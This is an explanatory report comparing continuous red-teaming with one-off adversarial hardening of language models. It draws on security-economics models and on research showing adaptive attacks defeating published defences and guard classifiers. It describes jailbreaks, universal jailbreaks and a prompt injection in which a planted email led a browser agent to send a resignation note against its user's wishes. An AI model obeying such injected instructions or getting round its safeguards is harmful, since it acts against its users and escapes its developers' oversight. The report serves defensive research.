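# Continuous red-teaming and one-off hardening of AI models against attack

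## The two approaches and why timing matters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer code, explain chemistry and act for a user in a browser or an inbox. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as for help with weapons or with breaking into other people's computers. Some users try to get around these refusals. Other attackers hide text in web pages and emails to make a model act against its user's interests.

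A developer can prepare for attacks before release by training the model on them and adding filters. It can also keep searching for attacks that work on its own system after release, a practice called red-teaming, and fix each weakness it finds. The two approaches compete for staff and computing time, and the best way to divide these depends a good deal on how fast attackers work compared with how often new models come out.

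### Attack speed and release speed

Representation rerouting, also called "circuit breakers", is a training method that disrupts the internal states that lead a model to produce harmful output. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) counted it among the best defences then available and reported that attackers publicly broke it within hours of its release.

New models arrive much more slowly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) is dated 23 April, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the successor's general release, is dated 9 July, 11 weeks later. GPT-5.5 had followed GPT-5.4 after only six weeks, which Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, described as extremely fast. If an attacker gets through a model's defences six hours after its release, and the developer changes nothing until the next release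 11 weeks (1,848 hours) after the first, the attack works for more than 99 per cent of the model's time as the current version.

The comparison is a little unfair to defenders, because the circuit breakers were a research release. Gray Swan, the company behind them, published its code and models, so anyone could examine how the defence worked. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an independent test published a few days later, included an attack guided by the model's internal activations, which customers of a closed commercial model cannot see. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, often needed only hours to develop universal jailbreaks (defined below) against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family. But OpenAI notes that the institute's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it enforced.

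The public has less access to models but can still get past their safeguards quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came with restrictions meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, reported that someone had bypassed them within days. Skilled people with unusual access probably need hours and outsiders may need days, both of which are short compared with six or eleven weeks.

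### Kinds of attack and how to count them

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has forbidden. For example, if a school's tutoring assistant is not allowed to write pupils' essays, a pupil who gets a finished essay by asking for it as a speech in a play has jailbroken the assistant. If the same disguise also produces lab reports and book reviews, without being redesigned for each, it is a *universal jailbreak*.

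Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. OpenAI reasons that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange must put in far more effort and gets worse results. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, which guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it said they do not aim to stop jailbreaks that are not universal.

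In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them against the interests of its user. TechInformed described a demonstration with the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation note. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and followed its instructions instead. An updated defence then caught the attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which defeat the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which defeat the intent of the user, who may lose private data or files.

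The usual measure of a defence is the *attack success rate*, which is commonly calculated as a share of either attempts or tasks. If testers make 20 attempts on each of ten forbidden tasks and succeed exactly once on each task, the rate is 5 per cent of attempts but 100 per cent of tasks. OpenAI uses both kinds of count for GPT-5.6. With its automated attacker, GPT-Red, it divides successful attacks by queries to the defending model. For universal jailbreaks, it counts how many cybersecurity tasks an attacker can complete. A reader who compares two published rates without checking the denominator can be wrong by a large factor.

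A system that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so testers also count *false refusals*, cases where a defence blocks or refuses a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process. Peng and colleagues, for instance, run each defence on a filtered set of harmless questions that people had asked ChatGPT.

An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker designs or tunes against a particular defence. If the school adds a filter that blocks any message containing the word "essay", and tests it on a hundred old messages that all contain the word, the filter will block every one. A pupil who knows about the filter can get past it by writing "composition" instead. Nasr and colleagues object that much published testing of defences misses such attacks, because researchers reuse fixed collections of attacks that worked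 on earlier models, or run general-purpose attack programs without adjusting them to the defence. Computer security researchers, by contrast, have long assumed that the attacker knows how the system works and has ample computing power.

### Adversarial training as a two-level problem

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The standard mathematical statement comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a model misread it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem as

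$$\min_{\theta}\;\underset{(x,y)\text{ from }D}{\text{average}}\;\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta\text{ in }S}\; L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr]$$

In the formula, *x* is an input, say a photograph of a cat stored as a list of numbers, and *y* is the correct answer, "cat". δ is the change that the attacker makes to the photograph, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, for example all those that shift no pixel by more than a small amount. θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *L* is the loss, which grows as the model's answer for the altered photograph gets further from *y*. The inner "max" is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. The formula averages this loss over examples drawn from *D*, the distribution of pictures and labels, and the outer "min" means choosing the weights that make this average as small as possible.

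In practice the two levels alternate. For each batch of photographs, the training program changes the pixels slightly in a direction that raises the loss, moves the picture back into *S* if it has left, and repeats this several times. It then updates the weights on the altered pictures as if they were ordinary training data. Because this changes the weights, the program searches for new alterations with each batch.

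The formula is attractive because it offers a guarantee. If the loss stays close to zero even for the worst change in *S*, no change in *S* will fool the model. But the guarantee covers only *S*, and it holds only if the inner search comes close to finding the worst case.

Both conditions are harder to meet for language models. The ways of rewording a request have no obvious boundary like the one around small shifts in pixel values, and the search is also much harder. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) describes adversarial training for text. Each training example pairs a harmful request with a harmful answer and a safe one. The inner search looks for the rewording that makes the harmful answer most likely, and the outer step then makes the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely for that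 rewording. A second term in the objective rewards good answers to ordinary questions, because otherwise a model could do well by refusing every request.

A program can't change a word by a tiny amount, as it can a pixel's brightness, so it has to try out substitutions. According to Nasr and colleagues, one widely used attack method runs for 500 steps and queries the target model 512 times at each step. That is 256,000 queries for a single string of 20 tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes. To reduce this computation, some researchers instead perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, which can be changed in small steps. They call this "continuous adversarial training". Here "continuous" describes the space of numbers being searched, not ongoing testing after release.

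A cheaper method is to collect known attacks once and train on the list. This replaces *S* in the formula with a finite list of attacks that worked on earlier weights or on other models. Nasr and colleagues describe the hope that training on a sufficiently varied collection will also protect the model against attacks outside it. It may not, since the tutoring assistant could learn to refuse essays disguised as plays and still write them as radio scripts. Searching for new attacks during training solves part of this problem because each round targets the current model.

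However, both methods stop when training stops. The weights are fixed after release, but attackers continue the inner maximisation (the search for input changes that cause the most error), using any changes they can think of.

### What a developer can change after release

The model is only one part of a deployed system, and the other parts are easier to change. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published for a limited release two weeks before the general release, describes layered protections: refusals trained into the model, real-time checks on its output, account reviews, and different levels of access for different customers.

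The weights are the slowest layer to change because the model needs more training and then new tests to check whether it has lost any useful abilities. A new release is the natural time to do this, but developers can also do it between releases. For example, OpenAI shipped a security update for the Atlas agent that included a newly trained model after its own automated red-teaming found a new class of prompt injections.

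*Guard classifiers* are separate models that read inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology or hacking. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the response with a list of prohibited kinds of help. Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in the family, also have a check that monitors activity inside the model as it writes and can pause the text being sent to the user. A developer can retrain a guard without changing the main model. Peng and colleagues based their approach, rapid response, on such retraining, and Anthropic warned users of Fable 5 that its classifiers might change with experience. A repair made for one model does not always work for another, because patterns of internal activity differ between models. OpenAI therefore trains and tunes the classifiers that depend on those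 patterns separately for each model.

System instructions, the text that a developer places before the conversation, need no training. OpenAI uses them to specify when an agent must ask the user for confirmation, and lists rapid updating as one of the benefits. However, they work only if the model follows them, and attackers can try to make it ignore them.

Account enforcement can also be quick, but it acts on users and doesn't change the model, so the jailbreak still works for everyone else. When an account passes certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may send it for automated or manual review, and may then block more of its requests, restrict its access or ban it.

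Most of these options disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights for download. People who run their own copies can leave out the classifiers and ignore the updates, so any hardening done before publication has to last.

### Dividing the effort

In *one-off hardening*, a developer does adversarial training or builds filters before release, then leaves these defences unchanged until the next release. *Continuous red-teaming* means searching for working attacks throughout a model's deployment and using the findings to improve its defences. The two approaches differ most clearly in their *exposure window*, the time from an attack's first successful use to the deployment of a defence that stops it.

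Suppose an attack first works two days after a release. If the developer relies on one-off hardening and its next model is due on day 77, the window in which attackers can use the attack lasts 75 days. If a developer instead notices the attack on day 5 and deploys an updated classifier on day 8, the window lasts six days, and the developer is unaware of the attack for the first three. If red-teamers find the attack and the developer deploys a fix before any outsider finds it, there is no window.

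Real windows are harder to measure than this. A window starts when the attack is first used, which the developer may never learn about, so the time from report to repair can badly understate its length. A repair may also stop one wording but miss a close variant, which opens a new window at once. The harm done by each day of exposure also varies. If one answer is enough to do harm, the damage may be over before anyone notices, but if an attacker needs weeks of troubleshooting, a repair in the first week can still prevent most of the damage. Peng and colleagues therefore make the value of quick repair depend on how misuse actually happens, as well as on how soon the developer spots it.

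Almost no large developer has chosen only one approach. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It also gave four outside firms more than a month to attack the model before launch, and committed to automated red-teaming for as long as the model is in use. In its ASL-3 safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic planned for real-time classifiers, a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, and a rapid-response process.

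Hardening protects users from launch, but only against attacks that the developer foresaw or that resemble them. Continuous red-teaming can adapt to the attacks people actually use, but it leaves users somewhat exposed whenever attackers find a weakness first, and it needs staff and computing time for as long as the model runs. Either approach can increase false refusals. A developer with one more engineer to assign has to judge whether that person would prevent more harm by blocking attacks before launch or by shortening the time that users are exposed to new ones afterward.

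## What economic and learning models say about when to invest

Companies that protect ordinary computer networks faced a similar choice long before AI developers did. A bank can't repair every weakness in its systems, so it has to decide how much to spend before an attack and how much to keep for repairs afterwards. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this decision mathematically. Their results are useful to AI developers, but the models rest on assumptions about losses, detection and repair that may not hold for AI systems.

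### Waiting for attackers to reveal the weakest link

An attacker needs only one way in, so the security of a system often depends on its weakest part. Böhme and Moore (2010) built their "iterated weakest link" model on this fact. In the model, a defender protects an asset against several threats and can buy a separate defence against each. The defender knows what each defence costs but has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost the attacker, who knows these costs exactly. In every round, the defender chooses which defences to add, and the attacker then uses the cheapest attack still open if it is profitable.

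Payment card fraud is an example of this pattern, in which attackers move to another weakness after defenders fix one. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell as expected, but the banks had not foreseen how quickly criminals would move to cash machines abroad and to purchases that don't require the card. Many banks then began issuing card readers that check PINs for online payments.

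In Böhme and Moore's numerical example, the asset is worth $1 million, there are 25 threats, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each one after that costs $1,000 more than the last. A defender who knows these costs exactly should buy 11 defences at the start and will then suffer no attacks. This number makes sense if the attacker gains what the defender loses, because the eleventh attack costs $25,000 and would only break even, and every later one would lose money.

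Böhme and Moore then make the defender less certain about the costs of attacks. In the table, σ measures how far the true costs scatter around the expected ones. They compare a defender who can buy defences only once with one who can buy more in later rounds. The return is the net benefit of security spending as a percentage of that spending.

| σ | One chance: defences bought | One chance: rounds with an attack | One chance: return | Repeated chances: defences bought at the start | Repeated chances: rounds with an attack | Repeated chances: return |
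|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With a little uncertainty (σ = 1), the defender with one chance buys an extra defence as insurance. The defender that can respond later buys only nine defences and accepts more attacks, but it avoids paying for defences against threats that turn out not to matter, and its return is much higher. When uncertainty is large, the defender with one chance has so little idea where to spend that it buys nothing. The defender that can respond later still buys some defences early, because it can fill the gaps once attackers have found them.

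A developer that runs a model on its own servers is in the second position, and one that publishes the weights for download is close to the first. The table doesn't always support waiting, because with σ at 4, the chance to respond later makes it worth buying seven defences at the start instead of none.

Two details of the model favour early spending, or at least complicate the case against it. Böhme and Moore find that a moderately uncertain defender should buy more defences at the start if they have large set-up costs that the defender can't recover. They also allow defences to interfere with each other, so that each one raises the cost of the next. False refusals could have this effect in an AI system, since every added filter blocks some harmless requests and users will tolerate only a limited number of these.

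### Paying for information before an attack

A defender who waits to invest gets information by suffering an attack. A company can get similar information from a penetration test, in which it pays people to break into its own system. In a weakest-link game that includes this option, a defender who starts testing does best to continue until no worthwhile attack remains. Testing almost always increases what the defender gets for each dollar of security spending. The game is simpler than real life, since it lasts a fixed number of rounds and the attacker has no strategy.

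Böhme and Moore's table indicates how much the information could be worth. If tests reduced σ from 8 to 1, the defender with repeated chances would buy nine defences at the start instead of three. Attacks would fall from 32.7 to 6.1 per cent of rounds, and the return would rise from 18.9 to 52.8 per cent, before subtracting the cost of the tests. Knowing more about attacks therefore makes more hardening sensible, because the defender can target it better.

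*The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model to software companies' work before a release. In the extended model, secure engineering makes the defender less uncertain about its vulnerabilities and makes attacks more expensive. Adversarial training could do both for a language model if each round includes a new search for attacks. Training on an old list of attacks may raise the attacker's costs, but the developer learns little from it about where the current model is weak.

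The rule about testing until the system is secure is harder to apply to language models. In Böhme and Moore's model, the defender faces 25 threats and can check each one, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to reword a forbidden request. Given how quickly the UK AI Security Institute got past GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, a developer that refused to release a model until testers could find nothing might never release it. In practice, developers have to stop testing before that point and rely partly on later repairs.

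### Learning from a long run of attacks

A defender who relies on repairs can easily overreact, for instance by moving the whole security team to whatever broke last week. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009), Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues asked how well a defender could do by reacting in a more disciplined way, without knowing in advance where the weaknesses are or what the attackers want.

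They describe a system as a network of points and links. A point might represent a company's web server under the attacker's control, and a link the step from there to its customer database. The attacker collects a reward at each point it reaches. The defender has a budget *B* to divide among the links, and an attack along the path *a* costs the attacker

$$\text{cost}(a,d)=\sum_{e\text{ in }a}\frac{d(e)}{w(e)}$$

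Here *d(e)* is the amount the defender spends on link *e*, and *w(e)* is the link's "attack surface", which measures how hard the link is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare defending a link to blocking a hallway with bricks, since a wider hallway takes more bricks to wall off to a given height. The attacker's profit is the total reward on the path minus this cost.

In each round the defender chooses an allocation, and the attacker sees it and picks a path. The defender then learns which path was attacked and shifts budget towards the links on it. Suppose that two links are equally hard to defend, with *w* = 1, and that each attack on a link divides its weight by 0.8. After three attacks on link A and one on link B, the weights are 1.95 and 1.25, so A receives 61 per cent of the budget and B 39 per cent. A smaller divisor would move more of the budget after each attack, and a divisor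 close to zero would send almost all of it to the latest target. Barth and colleagues bring the divisor closer to one as the rounds go by, so later attacks move less of the budget.

To measure the result they use *regret*, a term from learning theory for how much worse a decision-maker does than it would have done with the best fixed choice, picked in hindsight. In this case it is the extra profit per round that attackers make because the defender had to learn. Barth and colleagues prove that, for every fixed allocation *d\**,

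$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{profit}(a_t,d_t)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{profit}(a_t,d^{*})\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{\log|E|}{2T}}+\frac{B\left(\log|E|+\overline{w^{-1}}\right)}{T}$$

*T* is the number of rounds, |*E*| is the number of links, and the last symbol in the numerator is the average of 1/*w* over all links. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as attacks accumulate, and it grows slowly with the number of weaknesses because only the logarithm of that number appears.

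Both averages on the left use the same list of attacks, although a fixed defence might have attracted different ones. Even so, the bound also limits the attacker's average profit to the lowest worst-case profit that any fixed defence could achieve, plus the regret, because no attack on a fixed defence can be more profitable than the worst case for that defence.

The speed of learning is a bigger problem. For a system with 20 links, all with *w* = 1, the bound after 12 attacks is 69 per cent of the defender's budget. That is a weak guarantee, because spending the entire budget on one link raises the cost of crossing it by only 100 per cent of the budget. The bound falls to 16 per cent after 100 attacks and 4 per cent after 1,000. Repeats of old attacks count, so a browser agent that meets thousands of prompt injections could reach 1,000 quickly, but a developer that sees a dozen serious jailbreaks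 a year could not.

Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for the attacker's return, its total reward divided by its total cost, but this guarantee takes many more attacks to apply. If all 20 links start at the entrance to the system, their theorem requires about 12 million attacks before the return is within 10 per cent of the return under the best fixed defence. That number is enough in every case the theorem covers, and many real cases may need far fewer, but the guarantee may not apply within the first year.

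Reacting to attacks can also work better than planning for them, because a plan depends on a guess about what attackers want. A defender might have 20 targets that look alike, only one of which has any value to an attacker. If the defender doesn't know which one, it will probably spread its budget evenly, and the attacker will get 20 times the return it would get if the defender knew. A reactive defender learns which target matters from the attacks. Similarly, a software company that finds five equally severe flaws can put more effort into the one that criminals are using.

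The fixed defender in the theorem doesn't quite match a developer that hardens its model again at each release. But Barth and colleagues say their result remains qualitatively the same against a defender who changes its allocation a fixed number of times, which fairly describes a release schedule. They also give an example in which the best advance plan slightly beats every possible reactive strategy, so the comparison isn't biased against planning.

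Barth and colleagues' cost formula suits managers setting budgets better than engineers fixing individual flaws. In this formula, each extra unit of spending makes an attack a little more expensive, but no amount stops it completely. A single patch does nothing until it is finished and then blocks the attack. Barth and colleagues argue that the combined effect of many patches looks gradual to someone dividing a budget. This seems reasonable for a large network, but less so for a guard classifier that either recognises a universal jailbreak or doesn't.

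### Whether flaws run out

The value of continuous red-teaming also depends on whether each repair leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find. If it does, defending the model gets easier over time and attacking it gets harder. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, red-teamers may spend their time fixing flaws that no attacker would have found.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued that the second possibility deserved more attention. When a software vendor publishes a fix, it also tells attackers about the flaw, and they can exploit it on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix. Call the cost of these attacks *C*<sub>pub</sub>. If the researcher who found the flaw keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker finds it too. In that case a small group exploits it in secret, at a cost of *C*<sub>priv</sub>, until someone notices and the public phase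 begins. With *p* as the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

$$p\,(C_{\text{priv}}+C_{\text{pub}})>C_{\text{pub}}$$

For example, if secret exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, *p* has to exceed 80 per cent. Rediscovery is that likely only when flaws are few or attackers search thoroughly. Rescorla cites an estimate of 1.8 years for the average life of a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. If flaws disappear at a steady rate and last 1.8 years on average, the chance of finding a given one within a year is about 43 per cent. If they last ten years on average, the chance is under 10 per cent.

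Rescorla then looked for signs of depletion in a May 2003 copy of a US government index of vulnerabilities. He followed four operating system releases, each with between 39 and 111 reported flaws: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Neither straight-line nor exponential fits showed a significant fall in the rate of discovery for any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate. With so few flaws per release, however, his tests could easily have missed a slow decline.

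In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter traced 15 versions of the OpenBSD operating system over 7.5 years, separating old code from new. In the latest version, 61 per cent of the lines predated the study and had not changed since, and 62 per cent of the vulnerabilities reported during the study had also been there from the beginning. They found strong statistical evidence that the rate at which these original vulnerabilities were reported had fallen, but depletion was slow. Ozment had estimated depletion from a smaller data set in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), and he later added a note that it had started later and proceeded more slowly than he had predicted.

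*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable, although today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. Falling reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the project behind Firefox, and found that the number of people contributing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Still, given the longer records, depletion of vulnerabilities is more likely than not in code that stays the same for many years.

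OpenBSD kept most of its old code, so repairs to early versions still worked in later ones. A newly trained language model has new weights, so the developer can't assume that an old repair still works or that an old flaw is still there. A guard classifier may last longer, since the developer can carry it over and retrain it. It is therefore more plausible that repairs deplete the supply of flaws in the parts of a system that survive a release.

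Rescorla's argument against looking for flaws is weaker, though, for models that run on a developer's own servers. In his account, disclosure does harm mostly because some computer owners are slow to install the fix. The developer of a hosted model can update it for everyone at once, and needn't publish the attack first. If *C*<sub>pub</sub> is close to zero, the inequality holds even when rediscovery is unlikely, and the remaining objections are the cost of staff and any extra false refusals. With downloaded weights, the problem is worse than the one Rescorla describes, because some copies will never receive the fix.

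### Counting the days that attacks stay usable

The effects of detection, repair and hardening can be compared in attack-days, where one attack-day is one attack that works for one day. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that 12 new attacks on a model appear each year at random times, and that a new release every 80 days blocks all existing attacks. If the developer does nothing between releases, each attack works for 40 days on average, which gives 12 × 40 = 480 attack-days a year.

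Now suppose that the developer detects half the attacks and closes each detected attack five days after it appears. Six attacks last five days and six last 40, for a total of 30 + 240 = 270 attack-days. (This ignores the few attacks that appear less than five days before a release.) Raising detection to 90 per cent reduces the total to 54 + 48 = 102. Halving the repair time to 2.5 days, with detection still at half, reduces the total only to 255, because nearly all the exposure comes from undetected attacks.

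Hardening works on the number of attacks. If it halves the number of new attacks and the developer still detects half of them and closes these in five days, the total is 135. That is much better than faster repair but not as good as 90 per cent detection. In general, with *N* new attacks a year, a detection rate *q*, a repair time *F* and a release interval *R*, the yearly total is

$$N\left[\,qF+(1-q)\frac{R}{2}\,\right]$$

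With the numbers above, raising detection from 50 to about 82 per cent is worth as much as halving *N*. Under the formula, the best use of an extra engineer also changes over time, because hardening saves less as detection improves. Preventing an attack through hardening saves 22.5 attack-days on average at 50 per cent detection, but only 8.5 at 90 per cent. A developer with poor detection therefore gets more from hardening than one with good detection, though it may get still more from improving its detection.

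This result depends heavily on the assumption that a release closes every open attack. A developer can't train specifically against an attack it has never seen, so the attack may survive into the next model. If each release closes an undetected attack only half the time, such an attack lasts 120 days on average, with 40 days before the first release and 80 days after it.

| Strategy | Every release closes every open attack | Each release closes an undetected attack half the time |
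|---|---|---|
| No detection | 480 | 1,440 |
| 50% detected, closed in 5 days | 270 | 750 |
| 50% detected, closed in 2.5 days | 255 | 735 |
| 90% detected, closed in 5 days | 102 | 198 |
| 50% detected, closed in 5 days, half as many new attacks | 135 | 375 |

Detection becomes even more valuable relative to hardening, and halving the repair time saves only 2 per cent. If releases never close an undetected attack, the yearly total never stabilises. At 50 per cent detection, six more attacks go undetected every year, and each adds 365 attack-days to every following year. The total would be about 1,125 attack-days in the first year and 3,315 in the second.

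Attack-days are only a rough measure of harm. A universal jailbreak that thousands of people share counts the same as an awkward trick that one person uses once. The measure is also accurate only if a repair blocks both an attack and its close variants, which a developer has to test. The example also leaves out costs. Raising detection from 50 to 90 per cent might take one engineer or 50, and the strategies could rank differently by gain per dollar.

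### When the conditions for waiting fail

In arguing for reactive defence, Barth and colleagues explicitly assume that the defender can survive multiple attacks, see which attacks took place, and reallocate its budget without much penalty. AI developers meet these conditions for only some kinds of misuse.

Catastrophic losses are the biggest problem for the case for waiting, which depends on every loss being small. In Böhme and Moore's example with σ at 1, the defender who waits suffers attacks in 6.1 per cent of rounds, compared with 2.4 per cent for the defender who buys every defence at the start. Over 100 rounds that is 3.7 extra attacks, which cost $92,500 at $25,000 each, less than the defender saves on defences. If one attack in a hundred cost $1 billion instead, the same 3.7 extra attacks would carry an expected loss of $37 million, about 37 times the value of the asset.

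The regret bound does not limit the damage from a single catastrophic attack. The attacker's reward appears in both averages being compared and cancels out, so the bound is the same for a stolen password and a mass-casualty weapon. The reactive strategy also spends nothing on a link until somebody attacks it, so the first attack on each link meets no defence. Barth and colleagues accept that reactive methods are unsuitable for catastrophic attacks, because the defender gets no next round to apply what it has learned.

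When a prompt injection makes an agent send an embarrassing email, the user can usually survive the loss and the developer can learn from it. Help with a biological weapon is different, and a developer has good reason to spend heavily on preventing it before launch, even if years pass without an attempt. That spending may look wasted, because successful prevention leaves no incidents to count. The same developer could reasonably harden its models early against biological misuse and rely much more on monitoring and repair for ordinary fraud.

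Rivest and co-authors (2012) introduced FlipIt, a game of "stealthy takeover" in which an attacker periodically takes complete control of a system and the defender doesn't immediately notice. The defender therefore can't wait for evidence and has to take some precautions on a schedule, as a company does when it changes its passwords every few months. Regular retraining could be such a precaution for an AI model if it blocks some attacks that the developer hasn't seen. The second column of the table assumes that it does.

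Developers of hosted models have an advantage in detecting attacks because the conversations take place on their own servers, but they still have to recognise an attack among millions of ordinary exchanges. If a developer uses the same classifier to block and report attacks, the attacks it fails to block will also go unreported. The 90 per cent detection rate in the example would then be very hard to reach without an independent source of reports, such as a bug bounty or a slower second check on stored conversations.

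How easily defenders can reallocate a budget also varies. It is easiest with guard classifiers and system instructions, and impossible with downloaded weights. Staff are harder to reallocate than money, because a specialist in chemical weapons can't quickly switch to prompt injection.

Böhme and Moore calculate what is best for the defender and leave out the costs that weak security imposes on other people. They note that spending little at first may be sensible for a company and still warrant a public policy response. When a criminal uses a jailbroken model to break into a hospital's computers, most of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients, so a developer that counts only its own losses will wait too long to invest in security.

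### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

A developer applying these ideas during deployment needs a way to tell whether its current mix of hardening and repair is good enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes one. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer asks red-teamers to get past its safeguards and estimates how much effort this takes. It enters the estimate into a model of how many people would attempt serious misuse, how many of them the extra effort would deter, and how much harm the rest would do. The developer repeats the exercise while the AI system is in use, so it has a running estimate of risk and can respond when the risk rises.

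As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people a year want to use a model to cause a disaster, and that anyone who gets its help has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. If the safeguards take weeks to evade, perhaps 5 per cent of these people persist, and the expected number of disasters is 0.0005 a year. Then red-teamers find a universal jailbreak that takes an afternoon. If 60 per cent would now persist, the estimate rises to 0.006 a year, 12 times as high, for as long as the jailbreak works.

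The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how many people want to cause a disaster or how quickly they give up, and hired red-teamers may be much better or worse than real attackers. It also leaves out any jailbreak the red-teamers miss, so it can stay low because they failed to find one. Still, a change in the estimate may be informative even when its absolute level is doubtful, because the developer can measure a sudden drop in the effort needed to jailbreak the model.

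The calculation also gives a limit on exposure. If the developer accepts a risk of 0.001 a year, a universal jailbreak can be open for about 33 days a year in total. In the attack-days example, even 90 per cent detection left 102 attack-days. If every attack were a universal jailbreak and no two were open at once, that would be about three times the limit, and hardening that halved the number of new attacks would still leave 51 days. The developer would need both that detection and that hardening, and then a further improvement in one of them, or else it would need to limit who can use the model's most dangerous abilities.

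## What happens when attackers adapt to a fixed defence

A risk estimate based on red-teaming can only be as good as the attacks the red-teamers try. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported attack success rates near zero.

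### Twelve defences under attack

Three of the defences work by prompting. Spotlighting uses markers to separate the user's instructions from outside text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model still follows it. RPO adds a protective instruction that its designers optimised against known jailbreaks. Another three defences train the model on attacks. Circuit breakers target jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injections. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are guard classifiers.

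Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably taken control of it. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary the second time. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the incoming text probably caused it.

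Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and humans. All four propose an attack, score the result and revise the most promising attempts. Gradient methods use the target model's internal values to choose which tokens to replace. They proved unreliable, and the researchers used them only against RPO. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model makes five attempts in a row at a target and sees a response and a score after each. Training then rewards it for its best attempt. In the search method, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another grades the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries per task.

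The table shows results for the search method on 80 attacked tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to do simulated office and travel work and encounters hidden instructions. The rates are shares of tasks, and the search succeeds on a task if any of its attempts works. The fixed attack is a single template included in the benchmark.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
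|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 58% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack on every task even with no defence, so any defence added to it would have seemed perfect against that attack. On Gemini, PIGuard resisted attack best and raised the attacker's median number of queries to about three and a half times what it was without a defence. But it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74 to 39 per cent, which few developers would accept.

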